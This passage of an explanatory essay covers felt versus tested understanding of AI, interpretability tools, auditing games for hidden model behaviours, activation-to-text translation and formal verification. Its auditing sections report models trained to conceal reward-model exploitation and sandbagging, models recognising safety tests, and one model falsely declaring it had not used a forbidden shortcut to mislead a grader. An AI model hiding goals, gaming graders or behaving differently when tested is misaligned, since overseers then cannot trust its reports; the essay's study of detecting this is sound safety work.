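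The other experiment concerned the diagnosis of arthritis from scans. Some participants first wrote about how they differed from a radiologist, or from an algorithm. This lowered their ratings of the radiologist from 4.17 to 3.25 but did not significantly change their ratings of the algorithm (3.23 without the writing task, 3.51 with it). Bonezzi and colleagues conclude that people project their own thinking onto other humans more than onto algorithms, and mistake this projection for knowledge of how those humans decide. Simulation theorists describe the same reasoning from likeness, which here made participants confident without knowing how the radiologist decided.

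People may still understand judges in a looser sense. Most of us could guess that a long record of violence will count against a prisoner. Someone who rates her understanding at 5 may have this kind of knowledge in mind, and change the rating when she realizes that the researchers want a detailed process. In Dennett's terms, she has moved from the intentional stance to the design stance. The experiments can't rule this out, because nobody had to predict what a judge or an algorithm would decide. But this possibility doesn't explain why a remark about how easy the task is, or a few sentences about being unlike a radiologist, should change how well people think they understand someone else.

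The feeling of understanding is also linked to trust. The *Supplemental Materials for The Human Black-Box* describe an experiment in which 300 people imagined that a company had rejected them after a video interview. Their average trust in the decision was 4.05 out of 7 when a recruiter had made it and 2.88 when an algorithm had. Differences in felt understanding accounted statistically for 0.44 points of this gap, or a little over a third. People therefore had other reasons for distrusting the algorithm, which better explanations might not have removed.

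In separate surveys, the researchers asked participants how strongly they agreed that a decision-maker should have to explain its decisions. Average agreement was higher for algorithms than for people in assessing defendants (5.79 versus 5.17), recruiting (5.66 versus 4.73) and examining medical scans (5.77 versus 5.43). Bonezzi and colleagues suggest that we may hold algorithms to an unreasonably high standard because we wrongly think we understand the people they replace. This illusion may well explain part of the double standard. But participants wanted explanations from people too, so someone who loses the illusion could as easily ask more of judges as ask less of algorithms.

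### Making patients feel that they understand

Felt understanding can affect whether patients use a medical AI system. In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021) ran five preregistered experiments with 2,699 people. Participants overestimated how well they understood doctors' medical decisions. They therefore felt they understood doctors better than algorithms, which made them more reluctant to use an algorithm.

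Boston University's *Understanding and utilizing algorithmic-based healthcare services* (2020) describes an experiment in which some participants saw a single diagram of how either a doctor or an algorithm detects skin cancer from photographs of moles, based on asymmetry, border, colour and diameter. Those who saw the algorithm's diagram felt they understood the algorithm better and were more willing to use it than those who saw no diagram.

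A sixth study tested the idea with Google advertisements for a real skin-cancer app. The advertisements appeared 14,013 times. One version said only that the algorithm checks whether moles are cancerous. The other said the algorithm checks how similar moles are to cancerous ones in shape, size and colour. People clicked on the first version 3.29% of the time and the second 6.36% of the time.

A few extra words thus nearly doubled interest in the app without giving any information about how often it is right. The makers of an app that missed half of all cancers could run the same advertisement and might attract just as many people. Cadario and colleagues want to reduce reluctance because medical AI often outperforms doctors. If a system has such a record, the record justifies using it, rather than the patient's feeling of understanding. The diagram may also not be faithful, because a network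 trained on photographs could rely on features other than the four shown. Patients would then feel they understood the network because they had learned something false about it.

### Explanations that nobody reads

Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2025), in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, found that believing an explanation is available can make people feel they understand an algorithm, even if they never read the explanation. They attribute this to a sense of empowerment, and found that the effect depends partly on whether people think the explanation would help them use the algorithm better. This false sense of understanding can lead people to rely on the algorithm's recommendations without good reason.

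Other findings fit this result. In studies cited by Zemla and Corral, people thought they understood a phenomenon better after hearing that scientists understood it, and felt better informed when they had access to the internet. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) suggests that people may believe they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI system, so the illusion could grow as access becomes easier.

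If the hospital adds a button marked "How was this score calculated?" to its software, doctors who never press it may still follow the score more readily. The button could justify somewhat more trust, because a hospital that expects outsiders to examine its methods has a motive to get them right. But this justification rests on accountability, so it is only as strong as the chance that someone competent will press the button and complain if the answer is wrong. It gives a doctor no reason to think she understands the score herself.

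The same could happen with mechanistic interpretability. If researchers announce that they have explained part of a language model, users may feel that they understand the model better too, including the parts nobody has studied. The studies did not test this, but it would be a natural extension of their findings.

### People who know more about AI

Most people expect that knowing more about AI makes someone keener to use it. Before their main research for *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) asked four groups to predict the relationship, and 64% to 74% of each group expected this. All 36 executives they surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

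In seven studies, Tully and colleagues mostly found that people who knew less about AI were more receptive to it. People in countries with less AI expertise were more receptive, and students who scored lower on a test of AI knowledge were more willing to use AI for their assignments. The researchers think that people who know little about AI are more likely to find it magical when it does something that seems to need human qualities, such as judging whether a joke is funny. In one study, the relationship reversed for tasks that don't seem to need such qualities, with people who knew more about AI being more receptive to it.

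People who scored higher were less inclined to use AI, even though they generally thought it more capable and more ethical, and feared it less. Low opinions of AI therefore don't explain the difference.

*AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) narrows the finding by reanalysing one of the seven studies, in which 401 people reported how often they had used five kinds of AI tool in the past six months. The link between knowing more about AI and using it less was strong for image generators, design services, productivity tools and health apps. The estimated chance that someone had never used such a tool rose from 50% for people with very low scores to 82% for those with very high ones. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, it rose only from 27% to 35%, which could be due to chance. That link became statistically significant with the control variables that Tully and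 colleagues had used, so the evidence of a link for chatbots is weak, but the reanalysis doesn't rule one out. The study also relied on self-reported use and can't show that knowing more about AI causes people to use it less.

These results are compatible with those on medical AI, where people who felt they understood an algorithm were more willing to use it. Cadario and colleagues measured how well people felt they understood, whereas Tully and colleagues scored their answers to a test. A patient can feel well informed after looking at a diagram of moles and still know almost nothing about machine learning.

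Mystery put people off in the medical experiments, but on Tully and colleagues' account it seems to attract them. The difference may be that people want to know how a program diagnoses cancer but enjoy being amazed by one that writes jokes. Neither awe nor a sense of familiarity is evidence that a system works, so neither group's willingness to use it shows that their trust is justified.

### What people say they want

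In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) asked 2,475 members of the public what they want from AI, across seven studies. Participants valued interpretability regardless of how accurate or autonomous a system was, and thought it especially important when the stakes were high or the system was allocating something scarce. But when they had to choose between interpretability and accuracy, they put accuracy first.

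Longer discussion can lead people to value explanation differently in different settings. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two citizens' juries in Britain, each with 18 members who met for five days. They compared three AI systems that differed in accuracy and in how well they could explain their decisions. For health care, the jurors preferred accuracy, partly because of what the decisions meant for patients. In other settings they gave explanation equal or greater weight, partly because explanations would help people and society learn and improve. Thirty-six people are too few to estimate national opinion, but the jurors had much more time to think than someone answering an online survey.

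Survey answers are good evidence of what people value. If citizens think a rejected job applicant deserves an explanation, even if the system would be somewhat less accurate as a result, that is a reason to provide one, whether or not it improves the decisions. The answers also suggest which systems the public would accept as legitimate. They are much weaker evidence of what people would do. Someone may tell a researcher that explanations are important but never open one, and may be satisfied just to have the option.

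Public preferences also cannot show whether a known mechanism makes a system more trustworthy. Survey questions that ask people to choose between accuracy and interpretability impose a trade-off that often does not exist for predictions from tabular data. They also present the accuracy figures as certain, so choosing the more accurate system does not show whether a person would want to inspect a system whose future accuracy is in doubt.

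### Felt and tested understanding

How well people say they understand something (felt understanding) can differ a lot from what they can show (tested understanding), for instance by predicting what a system will do in a case they haven't seen. *Explaining public understanding of the concepts of climate change* (2020) describes an international survey in which over 70% of participants said they could explain climate change, but only about 41% correctly picked out the accepted account from three options. Even if everyone who chose correctly had also said they could explain it, at most about 59% of those who said so chose correctly. Some of the participants who chose correctly were probably guessing.

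The gap was much smaller for healthy nutrition, where over 70% made the claim and at least 63% passed. The feeling of understanding therefore has some value, but a person can't tell from the feeling alone whether it is more reliable, as with nutrition, or less reliable, as with climate change.

Only tested understanding can justify trust that rests on knowing how a system works, because an unread explanation or a line in an advertisement can as easily make people feel they understand a bad system as a good one. Trust based on that feeling would persist even if someone secretly replaced the system with a worse one, which is how Jacovi and colleagues identify unwarranted trust.

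A hospital could test its doctors by showing them invented patients and asking what score the system would give each one, and which change in the record would alter that score. If the system just adds up points, anyone who can add would pass. But this test covers only part of what a doctor needs to know. In the apartment experiments, people could predict the model's prices well and still miss its large error. The hospital should also ask its doctors to pick out patients for whom the score would be misleading, and include some patients unlike any they have treated.

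## Laboratory tests: whether inspecting a neural network reveals how it will behave

Researchers who study neural networks can take the same kind of test as the hospital's doctors. If they understand how a network works, they should be able to predict what it will do with an input they haven't tried, or find a fault that someone has hidden in it. Since 2025, several teams have run tests in which the organisers know the answer and the investigators have to find it.

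### Features, circuits and interventions

As a network processes a patient's record, each of its artificial neurons outputs a number. Researchers first hoped to find one neuron for each concept, but many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image classifier responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers usually explain this by proposing that networks represent concepts with combinations of neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a toy example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". With this scheme, a large network could represent far more concepts than it has neurons, since 1,000 neurons form 499,500 pairs.

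Researchers call such a combination a feature. To find features, they often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. They then label each pattern based on the texts that activate it most strongly. If they already know what they are looking for, they can use a simpler tool, a linear probe. For example, they could record the hospital network's activations for patients who live alone and for patients who don't, and fit a weighted sum that separates the two groups.

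A probe can find information in a network that the network never uses. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore urge caution about what to conclude from the presence of information in a network. To learn what the network uses, researchers have to intervene. They switch off a feature, or replace its value with the one it had for another patient, and see whether the output changes.

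Researchers can also look for a circuit, a set of neurons and connections leading from input to output that accounts for some behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) defines a circuit's error as the share of inputs on which its answer differs from the whole network's. A circuit that gives the same answer as the network for 970 of 1,000 patients has an error of 3%.

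These methods can produce three kinds of knowledge. If a probe shows that the network encodes the fact that a patient lives alone, researchers have read one of its internal states. If they trace how that information raises the patient's score, and suppressing the information lowers the score as expected, they know part of a mechanism. If they can then say correctly what the network will do with patients unlike any they have studied, they can predict its behaviour. A hospital mainly needs predictions, but most recent progress has been in reading states.

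### Searching for planted faults

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden fault and another team looks for it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one in which they trained a language model to exploit the errors of its reward model, a program that scores answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams looking for the hidden objective found it.

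Success in this game depended heavily on access to the training data. In a later version, an automated auditor with a sparse autoencoder won when researchers trained the autoencoder on the documents that had corrupted the model, but failed when they trained it on other text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) worry in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the autoencoder may have served mainly as a way to search the data for passages that revealed the fault. If so, the auditor found the source of the fault without uncovering much about how the network worked.

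Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test from 56 versions of Llama 3.3, an open language model from Meta. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and had been further trained not to admit it. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, audited each version 16 times with each set of tools. It finished each audit with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

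With ordinary conversation alone, the auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without any access to the model's internals. It used another language model to write many varied pieces of text for the audited model to continue. The researchers also tried five internal tools, including sparse autoencoders. How much these helped depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour and how strongly they had trained the model to conceal it:

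| How the model learned the behaviour | Training to conceal it | Average change in success from adding an internal tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing the behaviour | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Example conversations | Weaker | +0.9 points |
| Documents describing the behaviour | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

Each row covers 14 models, so the gains and losses nearly cancel out. The internal tools worked best on the models that were already the easiest to audit.

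In one of those easier models, the hidden behaviour was scepticism about laws to regulate AI. The auditor found it in 1 of 16 audits by conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which revealed features for AI governance and criticism of government. But the auditor found it in 15 of 16 with two of the tools that don't use the model's internals.

Sometimes an internal tool produced the right evidence and the auditor failed to use it. One model had learned to write programs that simply return the answers a test expects. The autoencoder gave a strong hint by showing features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. The auditor, Haiku 4.5, is much weaker than the best current models, and a better one might have followed the hint. Similarly, participants in the apartment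 experiments could see the coefficient for bathrooms but didn't notice the error it caused.

All 56 models had a hidden behavior, and the auditor knew this, so these figures don't measure false alarms. An audit could count as successful even with nine wrong guesses. One tool, which altered activations to make models more honest, often led them to report faults they didn't have, and the auditor's success rate fell to 22.3%. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate game in which auditors had to work out which of five models were concealing their abilities. In the first phase, they caught one of the two that were and wrongly accused all three harmless models.

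False alarms matter a great deal when faults are rare. Suppose an audit flags 58% of faulty models and 10% of sound ones, and one model in 20 is faulty. Among 1,000 models, the audit will flag 29 faulty ones and 95 sound ones, so only 23% of the flagged models will be faulty. If it flagged only 1% of sound models, that figure would rise to about 75%, even though the audit would still catch the same share of faulty models.

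Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, fairly readable part of its activations, whereas a fault from ordinary training may be more diffuse. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours will help with natural ones.

### Translating activations into text

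Experts take a long time to interpret features and circuits. In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that turns activations directly into readable text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the method in plain terms, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the details.

The method uses three copies of a language model. The original, called the target, reads a text, and researchers record its activation at one word, which is a long list of numbers. The second, the verbalizer, receives this list and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The third, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and tries to recreate the list. The closer the recreated list is to the original, the larger the verbalizer's reward, and training makes it more likely to write highly rewarded paragraphs. At the same time, the reconstructor learns to recreate lists more accurately from the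 paragraphs.

The researchers measure success as

score = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) / (average squared error of guessing the mean activation every time)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.50, or 0.70. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the paragraphs preserve much but not all of what is in the activations.

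The score doesn't require the paragraphs to be true or even to make sense. The two copies could have developed a private code, for example one that stores information in the order of the sentences. The researchers tested for such a code by shuffling the points in the text, paraphrasing it and translating it into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

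The text reads well partly because of how the training began. The verbalizer wrote nonsense without preparation, so the researchers first asked another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to read thousands of passages and suggest what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each. They then trained the verbalizer to write similar summaries from the activations alone. They acknowledge that this introduced unknown biases. A verbalizer that has learned to imitate Opus 4.5's guesses will produce plausible paragraphs even when it has misinterpreted the activations.

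### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method while checking Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The translated activations mentioned Russian well before any obvious cue, such as the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that some training examples had questions translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they searched the data and found such examples. This is a good use of the tool because the translation suggested an explanation that the researchers then confirmed by other means.

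In another case, the researchers gave the model a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculating tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The translations suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own result. To check this, they made an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributes to an output. In the graph, a feature for numbers ending in 91 contributed more to the answer than one for numbers ending in 92. The graph provided the evidence about the mechanism, since the translations only describe the model's state.

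The researchers also tested whether editing a translation could change what the model does. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about a man who grabs a carrot, and a translation at the end of the first line mentioned "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the translation and made related edits, such as "carrots" to "cheese". They then used the reconstructor to convert the edit into a change in activations, which they applied to the model. The model then usually aimed for "mouse" or "house", but the experiment succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were garbled. The researchers correctly predicted the direction of the change without a full account of how the model chooses rhymes.

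The most important finding concerned safety tests, in which developers place models in invented scenarios. In one, a model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that it could blackmail him. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how a model will behave in real use if the model has recognised the scenario as a test. Models sometimes write that a scenario looks artificial, and the researchers wanted to know how often models recognise this without writing it. They translated the activations at 50 random points in each response and counted the response as test-aware if any translation referred to a test.

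On tasks that check whether a model will do damage while coding, such as by deleting important files, 16% of responses counted as test-aware, although the model never mentioned a test. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, and below 1% for ordinary conversations on Anthropic's website. It was above 5% in ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never said it might be in a test.

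A small error rate could inflate these figures, because one mistaken translation out of 50 is enough for a response to count as test-aware. If each translation independently had a 0.6% chance of wrongly referring to a test, about 26% of responses would count as test-aware (1 − 0.994⁵⁰). The low figure for ordinary conversations shows that errors are much rarer there, but benchmark problems often look like exam questions, and the verbalizer may mention exams for that reason alone. The researchers wrote their grading instructions to exclude mere descriptions of a task's format, and they agreed with the automatic grader on 97% of 186 translations. But an error rate too low to show up in a sample of 186 could still produce much of the 26%.

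A further experiment gives better evidence that the translations reflect something inside the model besides the wording of the task. The researchers found a pattern of activations associated with telling the model that it was undergoing a test, then strengthened or weakened that pattern. The measured awareness rose and fell accordingly in all six evaluations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the measure moves in the right direction, but they do not conclude that its size is accurate. In the blackmail scenario, the measured awareness was even lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test, because the 50 random points usually missed the few sentences in which it did so.

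These readings show where good test results may not predict how a model will behave in ordinary use. A developer who sees that a model often registers a scenario as a test has reason to discount the result and can make the scenario more realistic. The readings don't show how the model would have acted if it had registered the scenario as real.

### How often the translations find a hidden motive

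Anthropic's researchers also tried the method on a model like the one in the 2025 auditing game. They had trained it partly on documents about an invented Oxford paper that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The model had learned to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal this. An auditor won if it discovered that the model had also learned that its odd habits exploited errors in the scoring.

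Auditors with translations won 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the training data. Without translations they won less than 3% of the time, even with other internal tools, including a sparse autoencoder. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, translated its activations, and read that this was a known bias of reward models. No auditor could have inferred from the recipe alone that the model knew this.

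This is a large relative improvement, but it leaves most audits unsuccessful. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden motive, and an auditor who would find it 15% of the time reports nothing. Even if the auditor never raises false alarms, the chance of a hidden motive is still

0.10 × 0.85 / (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90) = 8.6%

Ten clean audits would reduce it to about 2% if they were independent. In practice they probably wouldn't be, since an auditor may keep missing a motive for the same reason, such as the layer of the network from which activations are taken. When the researchers used a layer further into the network, the translations mentioned particular habits but not the idea of reward-model bias that connected them. Someone auditing a new model would not know in advance which layer to use.

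When auditors could search only the large body of text from the first stage of training, which contained the invented documents, they often found these documents almost at once, so adding translations brought no benefit.

### What the translations invent

The translations also contain false statements. In the couplet example, one quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. When the target model read a passage about Korean historical records, a translation named a source that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such errors at a substantial rate, and further training did not reduce it.

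The errors follow patterns that help users somewhat in telling which statements are true. Statements about the general theme of a text are more often true than statements about names or quotations. A statement that appears in the translations of several neighbouring words is more likely to be true than one that appears only once. Removing a true statement tends to harm the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference is too noisy to show whether any single statement is true.

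All these checks concern the text the target model was reading, which anyone can compare with the translation. But the statements that matter most for safety are about the model's own processing. When the researchers audited a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, they found that it had used a forbidden programming shortcut and then added a line declaring that it had not. The translations described this line as a way to mislead whoever graded the work. That may be correct, but there is no text to check it against. An error rate measured on statements about Korean history might overstate or understate the error rate for statements about motives.

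The researchers call the verbalizer a "black box, non-mechanistic method". It can't show which part of an activation led to which words, and its output could include conclusions that the target model never drew. It describes the model's state at one moment, but not how the model got there or what it will do next. Translating a model's activations with a second opaque system doesn't make the model more transparent by Filan's definition, which requires a breakdown into steps that a person could follow.

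Durán and Pozzi object that explaining one program with another leads to a regress. Their objection applies fully here, and so does the reliabilist reply that a good record can justify trusting an instrument. A translation can give a developer good reason for suspicion if such translations have often been right in comparable cases. So far, the record consists of a few audits and one case of a planted motive, all reported by the company that built both the tool and the models.

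### Several explanations for one behaviour

Tracing circuits is meant to reveal more than translation does, because a circuit is supposed to be the actual mechanism. But researchers may find several circuits that fit equally well. Méloux and colleagues studied this in networks so small that they could check every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

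A system could compute this in more than one way. It could check that at least one switch is up and that they are not both up. Or it could check whether only the upper switch is up and whether only the lower one is, and turn on the light in either case. The two methods give the same result for all four positions of the switches, but their intermediate steps are different.

The researchers tested explanations in the field's two common ways. In the first, they looked for circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour, then asked what each neuron in the circuit might represent. They found many circuits with zero error, and several consistent interpretations of the same circuit. In the second, they started with a method the network might be using and searched for neurons that behaved like its intermediate steps. They changed a step in the method, made the matching change in the network, and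 checked that the outputs still agreed. They tried only two candidate methods, and both passed perfectly at several places in the same network.

If two explanations predict the same output for every input, a person who only wants predictions can use either. Méloux and colleagues discuss this pragmatic view, on which a good explanation needs only to predict behaviour or allow people to control it. Researchers can check every input to an exclusive-or network because there are only four. But two accounts of the hospital's network might agree on every patient so far and disagree about patients in an epidemic, and then the hospital would need to know which one was right.

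Later work suggests that the problem also affects large models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested groups of neurons in three families of language models and found that more than one group can be enough to produce a behaviour. Two standard ways of switching neurons off also gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons. One sets a neuron's output to zero, while the other replaces it with a value from a different input. For example, if a neuron always outputs a value between 4 and 6, setting it to 0 may badly disrupt the network even though the neuron's small variations carry no information.

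*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that reasonable changes to an analysis lead researchers to different circuits that don't behave interchangeably. It mentions two papers that reached opposite conclusions about the same behaviour, and a third that judged both partly right. A regulator who received only one of these analyses would not know how much of it depended on the analyst's choices. Queloz and Beckmann's view that many mechanisms work in parallel may explain some of these conflicts, since two circuits could both be real.

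### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

A good test of an explanation method is to apply it to a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so a method that produces a convincing explanation of it will probably produce one for any network. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested heat maps of images this way. Some kinds of map hardly changed when the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers. Those maps mostly traced the outlines in the picture and showed little about what the network had learned.

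Thomas Heap and colleagues reported a similar result for sparse autoencoders in 2025. They trained autoencoders on language models with random weights and used an automatic procedure to score how easy the resulting features were to interpret. The scores were about as good as those for trained models. This can happen because even a random network preserves some information about which words it received, and a feature that responds to one word is easy to label. The result shows that readable features are not evidence of a meaningful mechanism. Researchers who claim to have found one should show that their method gives a different result when no mechanism is there.

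### A change of priorities

Sparse autoencoders also disappointed in practical use. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary linear probes on a model's activations detected harmful requests better than probes built on an autoencoder's features, especially for kinds of request missing from the training examples. The team then reduced its work on autoencoders. In December 2025, it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems and measuring progress by experiment.

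A linear probe may be enough for a hospital or developer to detect a known kind of problem. It can work without anyone understanding the mechanism, and developers can measure its errors as they would for any other classifier. But they have to know what they are looking for before they can train the probe.

Some researchers are now much more optimistic about full understanding. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata's 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread its early evidence, and that neurons in an old image classifier looked hopelessly mixed mainly because of faults in the classifier's design and weak tools for studying it. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same network size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. In a preliminary check of the language model Qwen3-32B, which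 counted each neuron's strongly positive and strongly negative outputs separately, about 90% had one main function.

In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that some readers hailed this as a historic breakthrough, while several interpretability researchers thought it merely good. Mowshowitz calls it an important advance but notes that the 90% is not directly comparable with earlier, much lower estimates. If the figure holds up, researchers may be able to study neurons directly instead of first training an autoencoder, but they would still have to work out how the neurons combine. Similarly, an engineer could not predict how an aircraft will respond to a failed sensor just from a correctly labeled list of its parts.

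Barez and colleagues ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer, and say it is unclear whether current methods can deal with the most serious failures. They propose a common framework for judging claims about mechanisms on five dimensions, with a procedure for applying them together, and cite recent calls for claims that other researchers can reproduce and could prove wrong. The explanation of why Opus 4.6 answered 491 is fairly testable, because if it is right, suppressing the "ends in 91" feature should make the model more likely to report 492. The claim that a model "was trying to mislead the grader" is much harder to refute.

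They also list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of the field. The danger is greatest when an inspection finds nothing, because a developer who reads a harmless translation has no particular reason to check it and may release a model that more testing would have stopped. If the translation looks suspicious, the developer can check whether it is right, as the researchers did when they tested their hypotheses about Opus 4.6 against training data and attribution graphs.

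Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed direction. Its main aim had long been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but it now gives more weight to research that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, December 2026). One reason is that developers may soon learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a monitor that reads only the written reasoning could miss more of what leads to an action. The team also increasingly needs to explain unwanted behaviour after it happens.

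Translating activations into text has proved easier than fully explaining a network's mechanisms, and Anthropic now builds tools that do this into monitors for models in use. Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. For now, a developer can use them to decide which responses to examine more closely, but still needs other evidence before treating a model as safe.

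## Mathematical proof: what can be guaranteed from a known mechanism

Inspecting a neural network gives developers some evidence about how it will behave on inputs they have not tried. For some conventional programs, engineers can prove what the program will do with every input it accepts, which is called formal verification. They write a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, and then construct a proof that the code satisfies it. A separate program, the proof checker, verifies each step of the proof.

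The hospital's points scale, which flags anyone with three or more points, is simple enough to verify by hand. Suppose the specification is that the scale never flags a patient who has had no recent hospital stay. Such a patient can get at most two points, one for age and one for living alone, so the specification holds for every possible patient. This proof covers only the scores, so it doesn't show that patients without a recent stay will remain well. A doctor who learned that the scale can never flag these patients might decide that it needs changing.

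### Programs with machine-checked proofs

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls memory and keeps other programs apart). Verifying its 8,700 lines of C code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof* states the theorem that the kernel's binary code "correctly implements the behaviour described in its abstract specification and nothing more". If the proof's assumptions hold, the theorem rules out whole classes of common programming errors.

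seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists those assumptions. The hardware has to work, and so do about 340 lines of low-level code (on ARM processors) and 1,200 lines of start-up code that the proof leaves out. Other devices in the computer must not overwrite the kernel's memory. A further proof, that secrets do not leak between programs, doesn't cover timing, so an attacker might still infer a secret from how long an operation takes. Engineers can examine these points one at a time, which is far less work than checking the whole kernel for every possible use.

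Few companies could devote 20 person-years to one small program. In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*). These libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned the tests into specifications and proved that they hold for 239 entry points, the small test programs that pass an input to a library.

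EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved the compiled program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing them all is impossible. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes an error in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. Claude corrected the errors it found and then proved the corrected versions.

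The theorems cover single-threaded programs for RISC-V processors, running in a mathematical model of Linux. Most personal computers use x86 processors instead. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) announced a proof covering one complete x86 program. The RISC-V theorems don't require the output to be right, so a decoder that turned every picture upside down could satisfy them.

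### Why it doesn't matter who wrote the proof

Nobody needs to read all the proofs described in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026), because an independent checker called Rocq accepted them. In the same way, anyone can check a completed sudoku without knowing who filled it in or how. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that proofs are an excellent task for language models because if a model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

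People therefore have to trust the checker and read the specification, but they don't have to trust Claude. Checkers can have faults too. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* reports that in summer 2026 a bug in the checker for Lean, another proof language, briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. The usual precaution is to run several checkers written by different people. Mathematicians did this when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Two of the checkers came with proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

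ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that the mathematician Daniel Litt said the Riemann proof was extremely likely to be correct but that no human yet understood it. Mathematicians have excellent reason to believe a result whose proof they don't understand. This resembles trusting a black box because of its track record, except that their confidence rests largely on knowing how the proof checkers work.

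The developers of a compression library proved in Lean that decompressing a compressed file of less than a gigabyte always returns the original. In an experiment described in kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers*, a Claude agent attacked the library over a weekend with 105 million test runs. The agent found no memory errors in the library's own code, but it did find two bugs. Both lay outside what the proofs covered, according to the result quoted in jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026). One was in the runtime, the supporting software on which Lean programs run.

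### A proof about a trained network

A neural network is also a program, and its developers know every weight, so in principle they can prove things about it. They could do this by checking every input, but for most networks that would take far too long. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding the mechanism makes a shorter proof possible.

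The researchers trained 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible sequences, which is few enough to check them all. On average, the networks were right for 99.92% of them.

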